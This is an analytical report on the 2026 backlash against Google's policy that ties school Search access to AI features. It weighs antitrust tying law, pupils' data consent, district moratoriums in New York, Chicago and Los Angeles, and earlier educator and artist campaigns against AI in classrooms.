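Cassie Creswell of Illinois Families for Public Schools, one of the groups behind the rallies, told Eng it was "fundamentally problematic" that a for-profit company was dictating how technology works in schools, including how safe or "commercially exploitative" it is. Mayor Mamdani agreed, writing in a post quoted by Rogelberg that public schools do not exist "to grow the profit margins of Big Tech". Josh Golin, director of Fairplay, which opposes marketing to children, wanted schools to teach pupils that Google "isn't a verb, but the name of a surveillance and advertising company".

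Senator Sanders and Lina Khan were more concerned with coercion. Bot Mutiny's *Google K-12 Plan Tying Search to AI Opt-In Draws Backlash, TechCrunch Reports* (2026) quotes their posts at greater length than most coverage. Sanders called the policy extortion because Google threatened to cut off Search. Khan wrote that the policy "highlights the danger of allowing an unregulated monopolist to control an essential service". If schools could refuse Google's AI without losing Search, Sanders and Khan would have little left to object to. Golin would still object, because he thinks an advertising company should not shape lessons at all.

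Suppliers have always set terms for schools, which is the obvious objection to this argument. A publisher decides what goes into a textbook, and the school board can only accept or reject it. But the board can read the textbook before buying it, the text stays the same afterwards, and turning down one textbook doesn't normally mean losing another. Districts adopted Google Search when it returned a list of links, and Google later added AI Overviews and AI Mode to accounts that pupils already had. It did much the same with Gemini in August.

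The argument is harder for the protesters to use when an elected official wants AI. New York's voters chose Mamdani, and he has the authority to run the high school pilots that AIM wants him to cancel. To oppose them, AIM has to argue that they would do harm or that families deserved more of a say. "Educators, families and school boards" also often disagree, and it is unclear from the slogan whose view should prevail when they do.

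### How far schools depend on Google

ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts Chromebooks in about 80% of US classrooms. The report gives this figure after one from a lawsuit against Google, so it may also come from the lawsuit. It counts classrooms rather than devices, so a classroom with two Chromebooks and twenty iPads could be included. Rogelberg's figure for the share of devices is from 2017, when Chromebooks were more than half of the devices in classrooms. Her more recent figure, 60%, is education's share of the worldwide Chromebook market, so it doesn't show what share of school devices are Chromebooks.

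The 150 million students who use Google's school products include students worldwide, and American schools have only about 55 million pupils, so the total can't be used to calculate Google's share of American school laptops. There is no good current figure for that share, although it is clearly large. AP calls Chromebooks the most widely used student laptops.

Schools depend on Google for more than laptops. Pupils write in Docs and hand in work through Classroom, so a district that left Google would have to move their files, retrain teachers and probably replace many of its laptops. American schools spent more than $30 billion on laptops and tablets in 2024 (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘America’s youth are now nothing more than a business opportunity’*), and few could afford to start again.

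Eng thought that Google's announcement "appeared aimed at leveraging that dependence". The charge is fair, but Google did not use its greatest source of leverage, which is the difficulty of replacing Classroom, Docs and Drive. A school that refused all AI would keep those products but lose Search, which is fairly easy to replace.

Google depends on schools too. If education really makes up 60% of the Chromebook market, which Rogelberg values at about $14 billion, Google can't afford to lose many large districts. By late November some districts were considering dropping its products unless it gave them a permanent way around the AI, according to ABC News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026). A district of half a million pupils, like Los Angeles, can put pressure on Google this way, but a rural district with one technician probably can't.

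### The "pipeline of future users"

Google's internal documents lend some support to Golin's claim that the company is in schools to build "lifetime brand loyalty". In January 2026, NBC News reported on documents about schools as a "pipeline of future users". One, a November 2020 presentation that became a court exhibit in California, included the line "You get that loyalty early, and potentially for life." Rogelberg writes that a Google spokesperson responded that the documents "mischaracterized our work". That is an odd description of the company's own slides, although a single presentation need not represent company policy.

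The presentation is good evidence that at least some people at Google saw schoolchildren as future customers. It is much weaker evidence about the November 2026 policy, because it predates both Gemini and AI Overviews. The parents who sued Google in December allege a "gateway strategy" for introducing young people to AI, which would connect the presentation to the policy, but no court has tested that claim yet.

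The policy may have more mundane explanations. José Antonio Bowen, a former college president who advises on classroom technology, told Rogelberg that Google seemed to be streamlining its products, "surely reducing internal costs". One version of Search is presumably cheaper to run than two. Jared Cooney Horvath, a neuroscientist and former teacher, guessed that the company was trying to "force people to use AI". Both men were speculating from outside the company. When Axios asked in 2025 why nobody could turn AI Overviews off permanently, a Google representative gave a more commercial reason, saying that people found them "so helpful that they come back and search on Google more often".

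Wanting loyal customers is legal and common, and a company with that aim may still make a good product. But the documents show why a board might not want to leave the choice to Google. If a feature brings pupils back to Google but teaches them less, the company has a reason to keep it that the school doesn't share.

### Pupils' data and parents' consent

The protesters' complaint about data extended beyond Google. The Chicago organisers wrote that dozens of applications approved for the city's schools shared pupils' data with AI models, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that parents had "no knowledge or say". The organisers did not name the applications or describe the data, which could range from anonymised essays to disciplinary records, so the claim is hard to assess. In their lawsuit, the parents also allege that Google has "sweeping access" to students' personal information.

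American law gives parents less say than many of them probably expect, because schools can share children's data with companies, or approve its collection, without asking parents. The main federal law on school records, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, lets a school share records with a company that works for it without parental consent, as long as the school controls how the company uses them. A separate law requires parental consent before a website collects personal data from a child under 13, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long allowed schools to give that consent for parents when the company uses the data only for education.

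Illinois has stricter disclosure rules, which require districts to publish the names of the companies that receive pupils' data and the terms of their agreements. If Chicago complied, the claim of "no knowledge" is an exaggeration, though few parents will read such a list, and reading it is not consent.

Much of this complaint is about schools rather than Google. The Chicago organisers' reading list included a $17.25 million settlement that PowerSchool, a maker of school software, and the city's school system had both agreed to pay. Kelleher (2026) reports in *Parents Push Limits on AI, Screens* that Jennifer Toure, a Chicago mother, told a board committee meeting on 3 December that she had learned only from her young children when they had watched television or done an online lesson at school.

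Bridie Lee of Schools Beyond Screens accused technology companies of trying to set policy "without anyone's consent". The same complaint could also be made about her Los Angeles school district's decision to block AI Overviews in mid-November. The district did not ask parents who liked the summaries, and it made no formal announcement, so Lee's group had to ask parents for videos of their children's screens to find out what had changed. Lee was "thrilled" with the result, and presumably most of her members were too.

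Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026) presents the parents' case as one about rights. Meetali Jain, who runs the organisation, said that parents "deserve to have a say in their child's upbringing, education, and safety". Parents could be given that say in at least two ways. A school could ask each family for permission, but it would then need other work for the children whose parents refused. Parents could instead act through the board they elect, but some would then have to accept AI, or do without it, against their wishes. The protesters used the language of consent for both.

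### Is Google tying AI to Search?

Khan's charge of coercion resembles an offence in US antitrust law called tying, which means supplying one product only to customers who also take another. The Supreme Court set out the modern test in *Jefferson Parish Hospital v. Hyde* (1984), a case about a hospital whose surgical patients had to use one firm of anaesthetists. A plaintiff has to show four things:

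1. The seller is supplying two separate products.
2. It refuses to supply the first unless the customer also takes the second.
3. It has enough power in the market for the first product to force customers to accept this.
4. The arrangement affects a substantial amount of business in the market for the second.

A plaintiff who proves all four does not normally have to prove wider harm to competition. The protesters treat Search as the first product and its AI features as the second.

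Courts treat two things as separate products if enough customers want them separately for it to make sense to supply them that way. Schools want Search without AI. Fairfax County in Virginia developed plug-ins to remove the AI summaries, and Altavena reports that software companies are competing to sell districts a workaround. Los Angeles disabled AI Mode on pupils' devices at the start of the school year, months before it blocked AI Overviews, and its pupils kept using Search in the meantime.

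Google answers that AI and Search are deeply integrated. A filter that hides the AI summary on a finished page doesn't disprove this, because it doesn't show that Google could sensibly build the page without the summary. But Google leaves the summary out when someone adds "-ai" to a query, so it can evidently produce such a page. If every other search engine combined search and AI with no way to separate them, that would suggest customers see a single product. Microsoft's Bing puts AI answers among its results, while DuckDuckGo lets users turn them off. The protesters have the stronger argument on this point, but a judge could reasonably disagree.

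The condition is the easiest element of a tie to show, since schools that want no AI have to leave Search off. But a school can refuse Gemini and keep Search, so the tie would cover only the AI inside Search.

On market power, the protesters can cite Judge Amit Mehta's August 2024 ruling in Washington that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search. The company handled nearly 90% of American search queries in 2020. The ruling does not settle how much power Google has over schools, which can choose a search engine for thousands of pupils at once. It also does not establish the monopoly in education technology that the parents' lawyers allege.

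**Business in the second market.** This is the weakest part of the case, partly because the AI in Search costs schools nothing.

### What follows from a price of zero

Mehta treated search as a market even though users don't pay for it, because search engines compete on quality and earn their income from advertisers. So Google could not defeat a tying claim just by pointing out that AI Overviews are free.

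Schools pay nothing extra for AI Overviews, which makes the harm harder to measure. In a typical tying case, customers pay for something they didn't want or lose the chance to buy a better version elsewhere. A school would have to show a different kind of harm, such as worse research lessons or more data in Google's hands, which antitrust courts have less experience valuing.

Companies that sell AI tutoring to schools have money at stake. Democratic members of Congress made this point in writing to the Justice Department and the FTC on 1 December, arguing that Google was using its dominance in search to "leap-frog the many other competitors" by putting Guided Learning in front of millions of pupils. A district that gets a free tutor with its search engine may well decide not to pay for one.

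That argument doesn't help the protesters, though. In *Jefferson Parish*, the Supreme Court reasoned that when a seller forces a customer to take a product the customer would not have bought from anyone, no competitor loses a sale. This describes a school with a moratorium almost exactly, because the school doesn't want AI from any company. A rival tutoring company, or a district that preferred a rival's tutor, would be the best plaintiff. The parents outside Google's offices would be among the worst, because tying law protects competition between sellers of AI, and the parents want less of it sold.

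Google could also defend itself by citing a 2001 ruling in the government's case against Microsoft, which had bundled a web browser with Windows. A federal appeals court in Washington declined to apply the strict tying rule, because combining software can improve it, and sent the question back for a judge to weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. The court limited this approach to "platform" software such as operating systems, so it is uncertain whether it would cover a search engine. If it did, Google could count any benefit to learners in its favour.

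The members of Congress also raised a theory that avoids some of these problems. *Dem Lawmakers Accuse Google of Strong-Arming Schools and Demand a Federal Investigation* (Charles, 2026) reports that nearly forty of them asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Google was using its search monopoly to "entrench its AI products" and to shield that monopoly from competitors. Chatbots may one day replace search engines, and pupils who get used to Google's AI have less reason to try another company's. This would be a claim of illegally maintaining a monopoly, which would not require two separate products. But the government would have to show that activity on school accounts significantly affects competition in search, which looks difficult.

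### What the courts have ordered

Mehta's 2024 ruling concerned internet search, not schools. He found that Google broke the law by paying companies such as Apple to make it the default search engine on their devices and browsers. Google spent more than $26 billion on these deals in 2021, and they kept rivals from getting the volume of searches they needed to improve.

In September 2025 the judge refused the government's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he let the company keep paying for default placement. But he banned exclusive contracts, including those for the Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors. In December 2025 he limited default contracts to one year. Google and the government both appealed in early 2026.

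The order bars Google from requiring phone manufacturers to carry Search or Gemini as a condition of licensing its app store or other applications. This restriction is close to what the schools want, but it protects companies that distribute Google's products, and schools only use them. The order does not entitle districts to AI-free search.

Khan's remark that "multiple courts" had found Google liable is accurate. In 2023 a jury sided with the games company Epic in a case about Google's app store. In April 2025 a federal judge in Virginia ruled against Google over online advertising, finding that it had unlawfully tied two of its advertising products together. A tying claim against Google is therefore plausible, but the customers in that case were publishers running a business, and the tie kept them from using competitors they might have preferred.

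### "Use another search engine"

The simplest reply to the protesters is that no school has to use Google Search. A district can switch search engines centrally, without buying new laptops. Kelleher reports that Chicago's chief information officer, Ed Wagner, told the board committee on 3 December that his office had begun exploring alternatives. His counterpart in Los Angeles, Jack Kelanic, drew applause at a November meeting when he said the district was not bound to Google's products.

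The protesters can answer that the alternatives are worse, and Mehta accepted that Google's search engine was the best. But the difference in quality matters less in a school than in a law firm, because a twelve-year-old can find an explanation of mitochondria on any search engine. If a district switched, teachers may have to rewrite some worksheets, and the district would have to make sure that the new search engine didn't come with its own AI.

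Their better answer is that Google made Search, in Tech Justice Law's words, "virtually irreplaceable through antitrust violations". "Virtually irreplaceable" goes too far, but Mehta did find that Google's contracts had held its rivals back. It is a little unfair to tell schools to go elsewhere when Google illegally weakened the alternatives.

They could also point out that Google's next condition might involve Classroom, which a district might be unable to give up even if it can manage without Search. Google has not threatened this, and its policy does not affect Classroom, but a board worried about control has reason to consider the possibility before signing another contract.

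David Siffert, who was happy for schools to drop Google, accepted the reply. His position is hard to reconcile with Khan's view of Search as an "essential service". If districts follow Siffert's advice and hardly notice the difference, that will show Google had little power over them and weaken any tying case.

### Disagreement over the remedy

The demand for AI-free search had the widest support. The three representatives who led the congressional letter, Becca Balint, Greg Casar and Pramila Jayapal, also wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to "allow students access to search without requiring AI capability". In New York, council member Shekar Krishnan announced that he and the council's speaker had written to Google too, and he promised an oversight hearing.

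Districts were already blocking AI themselves. Members of Schools Beyond Screens spoke to the Los Angeles board's AI committee on Friday 13 November, and by Monday AI Overviews had gone from pupils' devices. Chicago moved more slowly. CBS News' *Chicago Public Schools blocks generative AI on student account* describes the block as under way, but on 3 December Wagner still expected a week of testing before the filter reached every school. The filters give these cities most of what the rallies asked for, but they may not last. Los Angeles called its measure temporary, and a change to Google's results page could break a filter overnight. It is also unclear whether Google will tolerate the filters once its new controls begin.

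The parents' class action goes further. ABC News reports that the plaintiffs, who come from eight states, want a court order making Google "eliminate" Gemini from its education products, and aren't asking for money. Such an order would take Gemini away even from schools whose boards had chosen it, so the plaintiffs can't justify it by arguing that boards should decide. They have to rely on their other claim, that the product is defective. Few people would let a school board buy dangerous playground equipment, and if Gemini is dangerous in the same way, the board's opinion of it matters much less.

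How hard it would be to leave Google, as Siffert proposes, depends on what "leaving" means. Changing the search engine might take a few weeks. Replacing Classroom, Docs and the Chromebooks could take years, and the new supplier might be Microsoft, which also sells AI to schools. Educators Against AI favours a boycott. A teacher could start one in her own classroom immediately, but she couldn't remove AI Mode from her pupils' accounts, and another teacher at her school might be using it every day.

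Senator Gounardes's New York Focus Act would make the decision by law. A state law could bind every supplier at once, so a district would not have to bargain with Google on its own, and small districts would get the same protection as New York City. It would also move power from school boards to legislators in Albany, so a board could not choose to use more AI than the state allowed. Those legislators are elected too, but most of them by people whose children go to school in other districts.

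Class Struggle Education Workers wanted "workers control of technology", according to a placard that Pak photographed. Revolutionary Internationalist Youth made the same demand on another placard, alongside "No to Google dictatorship". Neither placard had details of how this would work. If it meant teachers and other staff would choose the software, it would take the decision away from Google without giving it to the parents who organised the rallies. Teachers know best what happens in a lesson, but they might vote for AI, particularly if it saved them hours of marking.

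## Earlier campaigns by educators and artists

Some teachers had already pledged not to use AI for marking. This is the first of eight pledges in *An open letter from educators who refuse the call to adopt GenAI* (2025), dated 6 July, sixteen months before the rallies. Parents' groups, child-safety campaigners and artists followed, and together they had made nearly all of November's arguments before Google announced its policy. Some of these people later organised the rallies, while others have no known connection with them beyond making similar arguments.

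### The educators' open letter

The open letter drew 1,467 signatures. Melanie Dusseau, who teaches English at the University of Findlay, signed first, followed by Miriam Reynoldson of RMIT University in Melbourne. Most of the people listed near the top work at universities. The signers promise not to promote products such as ChatGPT and Gemini, not to rewrite courses to include AI, and to respect students who also refuse to use AI.

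Their reasons overlap a good deal with those given at the November protests. They object to marketing pressure, chatbots that young people come to depend on emotionally, AI's effect on carbon emissions, and the "piracy of countless creators' and artists' work." They discuss creativity only as work that adults do for a living and don't mention children's imagination.

The letter's signers wanted the right to refuse to use AI. In *The Right to Resist*, Furze (2025) defended them against critics who saw the letter as a backward attempt to ban AI. Its eight promises bound only the people who signed it, so a signer's colleague could still use Gemini in every lesson, which a moratorium would prevent.

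Calls for a pause predate the letter. In March 2024, researchers Ben Williamson, Alex Molnar and Faith Boninger published a report called *Time for a Pause* through the National Education Policy Center in Colorado. That month, CU Boulder Today (2024), the University of Colorado's news site, published an interview urging people to ask their representatives for a state body to regulate AI in schools. Two years later, Fairplay cited the report in its own call for a pause, which Boninger publicly backed.

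### The New York coalition

AIM also began in 2025. Clancy writes in *A Week Inside*, a post for Fairplay's blog, that parents formed it because the city allowed any AI product in any classroom, from preschool up, if it met "dubious privacy standards". Leonie Haimson runs Class Size Matters, which campaigns for smaller classes. Her *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI* first addressed Mamdani as mayor-elect, so the coalition's petition must date from the last weeks of 2025.

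By April 2026 the coalition had about ten member groups, according to Class Size Matters' *Parents, Teachers, Students and Advocates Rally at City Hall* (2026). One was MORE-UFT, a teachers' caucus inside a union whose leaders were making agreements with AI companies. Another was Climate Families NYC, which hosts AIM's web page. Its membership in the coalition largely explains why a protest about search engines in schools also dealt with data centres.

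The campaign grew after the Education Department published draft rules on AI in March. In AIM Coalition's *The City's AI Guidance Throws Kids to the Wolves*, Clancy told supporters that the city's 45-day consultation looked like "window dressing", but that they should use the time to organise. The petition had about 1,600 signatures then and nearly 2,000 by mid-April. MORE-UFT later put the number above 4,000, which is respectable for a volunteer campaign but very small relative to the size of New York's school system.

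On 16 April the coalition rallied at City Hall, where Haimson described a recent incident in the fifth-grade class of a friend's son. After the class read a poem, the teacher asked them to draw a picture about it, but said that anyone who didn't want to draw could upload the poem to Gemini and have it make the image. Haimson had the story second-hand and gave no names. If accurate, it illustrates the argument about imagination better than anything on record from the November rallies.

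Haimson was also attacking Google by name seven months before the rallies. In *While we rally for a moratorium on AI, DOE officials mingle* (2026), a post on her blog, NYC Public School Parents, she wrote that at least 18 senior education officials had attended a San Diego conference that Google co-sponsored, that the department's chief academic officer was a Google fellow, and that Google had subsidised the draft rules. These are a campaigner's allegations, but they show that the complaint about corporate control didn't begin with Search.

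Later that month the coalition won its first victories. On 27 April the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, withdrew a plan for a high school centred on AI. Two days later more than 100 people testified at a nearly seven-hour meeting of the Panel for Educational Policy, the city's school board. Most speakers opposed any AI in the classroom, according to Chalkbeat's *The AI rebellion grows in NYC*. Its headline says that all the speakers demanded a moratorium, but this is probably an overstatement, since Haimson's account, NYC Public School Parents' *Last night at the PEP, we defeated another AI product* (2026), mentions pupils who had come to ask for their middle school to expand.

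Julia Nasef, a student member of the panel, argued that "some of the most important learning happens when students struggle." But she reported that many of her peers found AI helpful for understanding maths and science, and she asked for clear guidelines.

The panel voted on 30 contracts that night, three of which involved educational technology. Of those three, it rejected only the one for Age of Learning, a program for children from preschool to second grade. According to Haimson, the contract was described as containing no AI products except an optional feature that could generate recommendations. The panel approved a $500,000 contract with Kaplan, which had recently added AI to its test preparation and had suffered a large data breach. The panel may have cared more about the children's age than about the amount of AI. One member, Naveed Hasan, had supported the AI high school but now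 supported a two-year moratorium. The chair, Greg Faulkner, said that the idea of a moratorium concerned him but that he didn't know enough about the technology.

On 9 June the coalition returned to City Hall with the actress Ilana Glazer and a letter from 29 of the 51 City Council members. Bamberger, in *Slow down AI rollout in NYC public schools*, noted that the signers ranged from democratic socialists to a Republican. Gioino (2026), in *Mamdani to New York City kids*, and MORE-UFT describe the letter as a request for a two-year pause. The text, which Class Size Matters (2026) published, mentions the two-year petition but sets no length itself. The council members asked the city to pause AI until it had "rigorous guardrails", with an exception for lessons about the technology's risks. Their version would have left more room for such lessons than the coalition's early memo.

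### Fairplay's five-year pause

Fairplay published its national call on 16 April, the day of AIM's first City Hall rally. Haimson called the timing serendipitous, and it may have been, but the two campaigns were connected. Clancy had helped write Fairplay's statement, Fairplay's director Josh Golin spoke at the rally, and two children delivered the statement to the mayor's office along with AIM's petition.

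According to Fairplay's *Pause GenAI in PreK-12 Schools for 5 Years, Orgs and Experts Say* (2026), 120 organisations and 142 experts supported the statement. They wanted schools to stop using generative AI with pupils for five years, and afterwards to admit only products that met five requirements. Among other things, a product would have to "demonstrate absolute safety" and never be used for cheating. No product could meet these requirements if officials read them strictly, since even playgrounds aren't absolutely safe and pupils can cheat with a calculator. Unless officials read them generously, the proposal is therefore closer to a ban than a five-year pause.

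Fairplay's full statement, *Coalition of Organizations and Experts Calls for Pause on Generative AI* (2026), contains many of the arguments later made at the November protests. Among many other complaints, its signers wrote that AI encourages cognitive offloading and impedes creativity and research skills, and they cited work on the poor sourcing of AI search engines.

Fairplay modeled its campaign on the one against phones in schools. David Monahan, who directs Fairplay's campaigns, told ParentMap that parents had learned from phone bans, by then law in 23 states, that they could change school policy. Haimson made the same comparison more impatiently, saying that the phone bans had taken over ten years.

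### The Chicago pledge and the Gemini plan

Shortly before Chicago's first election for all 21 school board seats, the parent group Illinois Families for Public Schools asked every candidate to sign a pledge. According to Axios' *School board candidates split on AI use limits* (2026), the pledge called for a three-year moratorium on generative AI, a chief privacy officer, no individual devices before third grade, and no collection of biometric data except where disability law required it. The biometric clause was aimed partly at Amira, a reading tutor that records young children's voices.

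By the start of September, 23 of the 45 candidates had signed the pledge, according to Chalkbeat's *Chicago school board candidates sign pledge to ban AI use in schools* (2026). The eleven or more signers who won seats would form a majority of the board if they all keep their word, which isn't certain. Debby Pope signed but worried that an outright ban might stop the district from teaching children how AI works. Ellen Rosenfeld, who was running unopposed, declined, partly because she wasn't sure the board had the power to impose such a policy.

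The campaigners also took credit for ending a plan to give Gemini to high school pupils. The organisers wrote in their Action Network call to the November rally that the district had "hastily reversed" the plan in August after an uproar from families. District officials told Chalkbeat that they had only briefly considered the plan and had put it on hold in May, on teachers' advice.

The accounts fit together if officials shelved the plan in spring and told few people. In mid-August Cassie Creswell, who leads the parents' group, was still warning Axios that the chatbot was about to reach every high school pupil's Chromebook. She had some reason to think so, since Chicago Public Schools listed Gemini among its active pilots and described the pilot as a step before considering wider use. *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) reported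 that Google opened Gemini to pupils under 18 that month. But if the May date is right, neither that decision nor the August uproar caused officials to shelve the plan.

### What New York and Los Angeles decided

AIM had asked New York for two years without generative AI in schools, from preschool to twelfth grade. On 2 September, Mayor Mamdani announced one year without it, from preschool to eighth grade, covering nearly 600,000 pupils. *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) lists exceptions for pupils with disabilities, pupils learning English and career programmes such as computer science. Teachers could still use AI to plan lessons.

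Up to 50,000 high school pupils could join pilots of five AI tools. None of the tools is a Google product, despite the company's reported funding. Clancy objected that the pupils would be "guinea pigs for big tech". A class using Quill, the tool for English lessons, may spend no more than 15 minutes a week on it.

The coalition can claim some of the credit. Samuels met with its members twice and later admitted that the March rules had "missed the mark". Jennifer Gutiérrez, a council member who had signed the June letter, called the new policy a "testament to parent and community organizing". But parents elsewhere were pushing for similar changes. *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (Klein, 2026) reports that seven states, Republican and Democratic, had passed laws on classroom devices and software during the year. Klein also notes that New York blocked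 ChatGPT soon after its release and later reversed the decision, so the one-year pause may not be extended.

Los Angeles went further with much less argument. Members of Schools Beyond Screens went to a board committee meeting the same day to demand a moratorium on student AI use, and learned there that the district already had one, covering pupils of every age on district-owned devices. Blume (2026), in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*, reports that senior administrators had imposed it on their own authority, in the spirit of the board's June vote to limit screen time. The news surprised board members as well as the parents. Nick Melvoin didn't object to the moratorium but was uneasy that it "didn't really come from the board".

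Bridie Lee put aside her prepared speech and thanked the staff. "Perhaps our work here is done," she said, although neither families nor the school board had made the decision.

### The artists' letter to Mayor Mamdani

In June 2026, nearly 500 artists, writers and actors asked Mamdani for the same two-year moratorium on AI that AIM wanted, covering the city's classes for two-year-olds through twelfth grade. Farfan (2026), in *Hundreds of Artists Ask NYC Mayor to Ban AI in Schools*, lists the photographers Nan Goldin and Laurie Simmons and the illustrator Molly Crabapple among the signatories. Later that summer, MORE-UFT put the number of signatories at almost 1,000. ArtDependence reports that AIM started the campaign, so the letter shows that many artists agreed with the coalition, but not that they reached that view independently.

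The artists wrote that "generative AI is built on theft" because companies had taken the work of "countless creatives" who made New York a capital of art. They argued that the industry had come into classrooms to gather new material for its products, harvest data and "capture an entire generation of dependent customers". Their argument implies that companies take pupils' work as they took artists' work, but they gave no example of a company training AI on a child's schoolwork. Their claim about customers has more support, because in a 2020 slide Google staff wrote about winning loyalty early.

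The artists called children "natural-born creatives" and "innate innovators" whose future the city was sacrificing to enrich the wealthy, but their argument relied less on creativity than this language suggests. When they listed AI's harms to children, they named reduced cognition, worse mental health and stunted social skills, but not damage to imagination. They also didn't explain how a chatbot could damage creativity if it is inborn. The natural answer, which the Chicago organisers implied in November, is that an inborn talent weakens without practice.

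The rest of the letter covers racial and gender bias, surveillance, utility bills, pollution, drought and carbon emissions. The artists also said that no independent study had shown a lasting benefit from AI in schools. Mamdani made a similar point in September, when he told reporters that the only favourable research he had seen on younger pupils came from companies that stood to profit.

### Strikes and lawsuits before the letter

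Artists had been fighting AI over their own work for three years by then. Hollywood's writers went on strike in May 2023 and its actors in July, over pay as well as AI, and both had agreements by that November. Under the writers' agreement, studios can't make writers use AI and must tell them when material they receive was generated by it. The actors' agreement requires studios to get consent and pay when they make a digital copy of a performer. Both unions gained a say in how studios use AI on their members, but did not get it removed from film-making. That outcome is closer to the educators' open letter than to a moratorium.

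The copyright suits have had mixed results. In January 2023 three artists, including the cartoonist Sarah Andersen, sued the makers of several image generators, and in August 2024 a judge let their main copyright claims go ahead. By then Andersen, two other cartoonists and a photographer had also sued Google over its image generator, Imagen. The best-known rulings came in cases about books. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco held that Anthropic could lawfully train AI on books it had bought but could not keep a library of pirated copies, and the company later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. Two days after that ruling, another judge in the same court ruled for Meta but suggested that authors with better evidence of lost sales would often win.

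Based on these rulings, "built on theft" fairly describes how some companies obtained some books, but it is a much weaker description of the training itself. One judge found the training lawful, while another thought such training might often be unlawful.

### What reached the November rallies

The table compares the main campaigns with the rallies. The last column draws on the organisers' calls and on reports from the day. It may leave out things speakers said, since hardly anyone recorded the speeches.

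| Claim | Educators' letter, July 2025 | Fairplay, April 2026 | Artists' letter, June 2026 | Rallies, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | Adults' creative labour | Harm to children's creativity | Children as "natural-born creatives" | Lost practice in "creating" |
| Theft of artists' work | Yes | Not among its six main threats | Yes, the opening charge | Not in New York's call |
| Librarians | No | Research skills only | No | A librarians' group attended |
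| Corporate control | Sales pressure | Marketing and lobbying | "Dependent customers" | The main charge |
| Safety | Emotional dependence, suicides | Mental health, self-harm | Mental health, briefly | Emma v. Google |
| Environment | Emissions | Yes | Pollution, drought, emissions | Data centres |

The November protesters repeated earlier arguments about corporate control, safety and the environment almost unchanged, and many of the same people were involved. Clancy spoke in New York in November. Creswell's group and Schools Beyond Screens helped to organise the rallies. The Chicago organisers quoted Golin, and AIM listed Fairplay's statement as background reading in *Tell Google*. State senator Andrew Gounardes, who had praised the city's restrictions in September, spoke at the New York rally. Among the artists, Comix Action had already spoken at one of AIM's June rallies.

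No comparable link connects the rallies to the educators' open letter, the Hollywood strikes or the copyright suits. The wording is sometimes strikingly similar, but people selling AI tend to call it "inevitable", and opponents could easily have picked up the word without reading each other. The educators rejected the "narrative of its inevitability", MORE-UFT used nearly the same words a year later, and Mamdani told reporters that AI in early education was not inevitable. The council members, Fairplay and the Chicago group all cite a January 2026 report from the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, so the claims they base on it are not independent findings. The report concludes that AI's risks to children's education currently outweigh its benefits.

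The accusation of theft opened the artists' letter, but AIM left it out of its own call five months later, although artists were due to speak. It may have been hard to fit in alongside the more immediate concerns of parents, who were angry about a search engine and a child's mental health crisis. The call also omitted racial bias, which several speakers had raised in April. Librarians joined only in November, when the argument had moved to search.

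Google's announcement gave the movement a single opponent and a reason to protest in several cities on one day. It also brought in people concerned mainly about monopoly, such as Lina Khan, and eventually the Google staff whose petition Carrillo and Schmitz reported. The anti-monopoly group Economic Liberties had already urged New York to adopt a moratorium, but monopoly was a minor theme until November.

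The announcement also exposed a gap in the September policies. Klein reports that city officials had said they would drop any classroom tool whose AI they couldn't switch off. Taken literally, that rule already required New York to stop pupils up to eighth grade from using Google Search, because it came with AI Overviews. Google's terms in November gave the city the same choice between accepting the AI and dropping the tool. The rule may have been easier to announce when it seemed to be about reading tutors.

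### Does the artists' own interest matter?

The artists were open about their stake, writing that AI in schools would confine children, "and us", to a permanent underclass. Anyone who discounts research funded by AI companies, as Mamdani does, has similar reason to be somewhat suspicious of people who compete with AI for work.

A school moratorium would be a poor way to protect illustrators' incomes, though. Advertising agencies could still use image generators, and if the moratorium worked as the artists hope, the city would produce more people who can draw and want to be paid for it. Some artists do earn money from school visits and workshops, and all of them might eventually benefit from a public that values handmade work, but these interests are small or distant. Resentment of the companies is more likely to bias the artists than money is.

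That bias matters more for some claims than for others. Artists are the injured party when companies take their work without permission, and they are often the best witnesses to it. But whether the work was taken doesn't affect what AI does to a child. If Google paid every artist for every picture, a ten-year-old who let Gemini draw her creature would still miss the same amount of practice. The educators' letter links theft to schools differently. Its fifth pledge argues that a school that punishes pupils for copying sets a poor example by promoting software that, in the signers' view, depends on copying.

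The artists spoke about children's cognition and mental health, subjects on which they know no more than other adults. They would have been more persuasive on how a person learns to draw or write, since many of them have drawn or written for decades and some teach. That testimony, like the comics creators', would still need support from people without a stake, such as Nasef, who wanted rules for AI in her school rather than a ban.

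## The case made by Google and by educators who want AI in schools

Julia Nasef prefers rules to a ban, which is close to what Google says it wants. "We believe schools should have control over AI in their classrooms," Phillips said in a statement that Rubin quotes in *Google Says Schools Can’t Have Search Without AI*. Many educators want AI in schools for their own reasons, some of which are better than Google's.

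### Google's reasons

Google's strongest point is that, under the new default, a district that does nothing will have neither Gemini nor Search on its pupils' accounts. Rubin reports that some responsible-technology nonprofits thought Google was finally giving schools the off switch they had asked for, but had explained it badly. Tammy Wincup, who runs the school filtering company Securly, took a similar view. The anger surprised her because firms like hers had been "having to hack all of these pieces" for decades. But she has a financial stake. The day after Google published its terms, Securly announced that it could block AI Overviews, and it would probably sell fewer filters if Google offered AI-free search.

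School administrators could already manage the Gemini chatbot in 2025 from the Admin console, the control panel for school accounts, according to Google's *5 new ways we're helping students and young people learn and grow*, which said this control would soon cover younger pupils too. The November default for the chatbot mostly reversed Google's decision in August to turn it on for pupils.

Kelly Gonez, a member of the Los Angeles school board, did not think Google was responding to what districts wanted. *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* (Merod, 2026) reports her telling a committee meeting on 13 November that the timing was "not coincidental", because the country's two largest districts had just restricted pupils' use of AI. *Google Ties Search in Schools to Gemini* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that both cities had kept using Search for pupils' research. The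 new policy stops them from restricting AI while keeping Search. The timing fits Google's account as well as Gonez's, because districts that restrict AI are the most likely to ask for an off switch, but they also have the most to lose if the switch also turns off Search.

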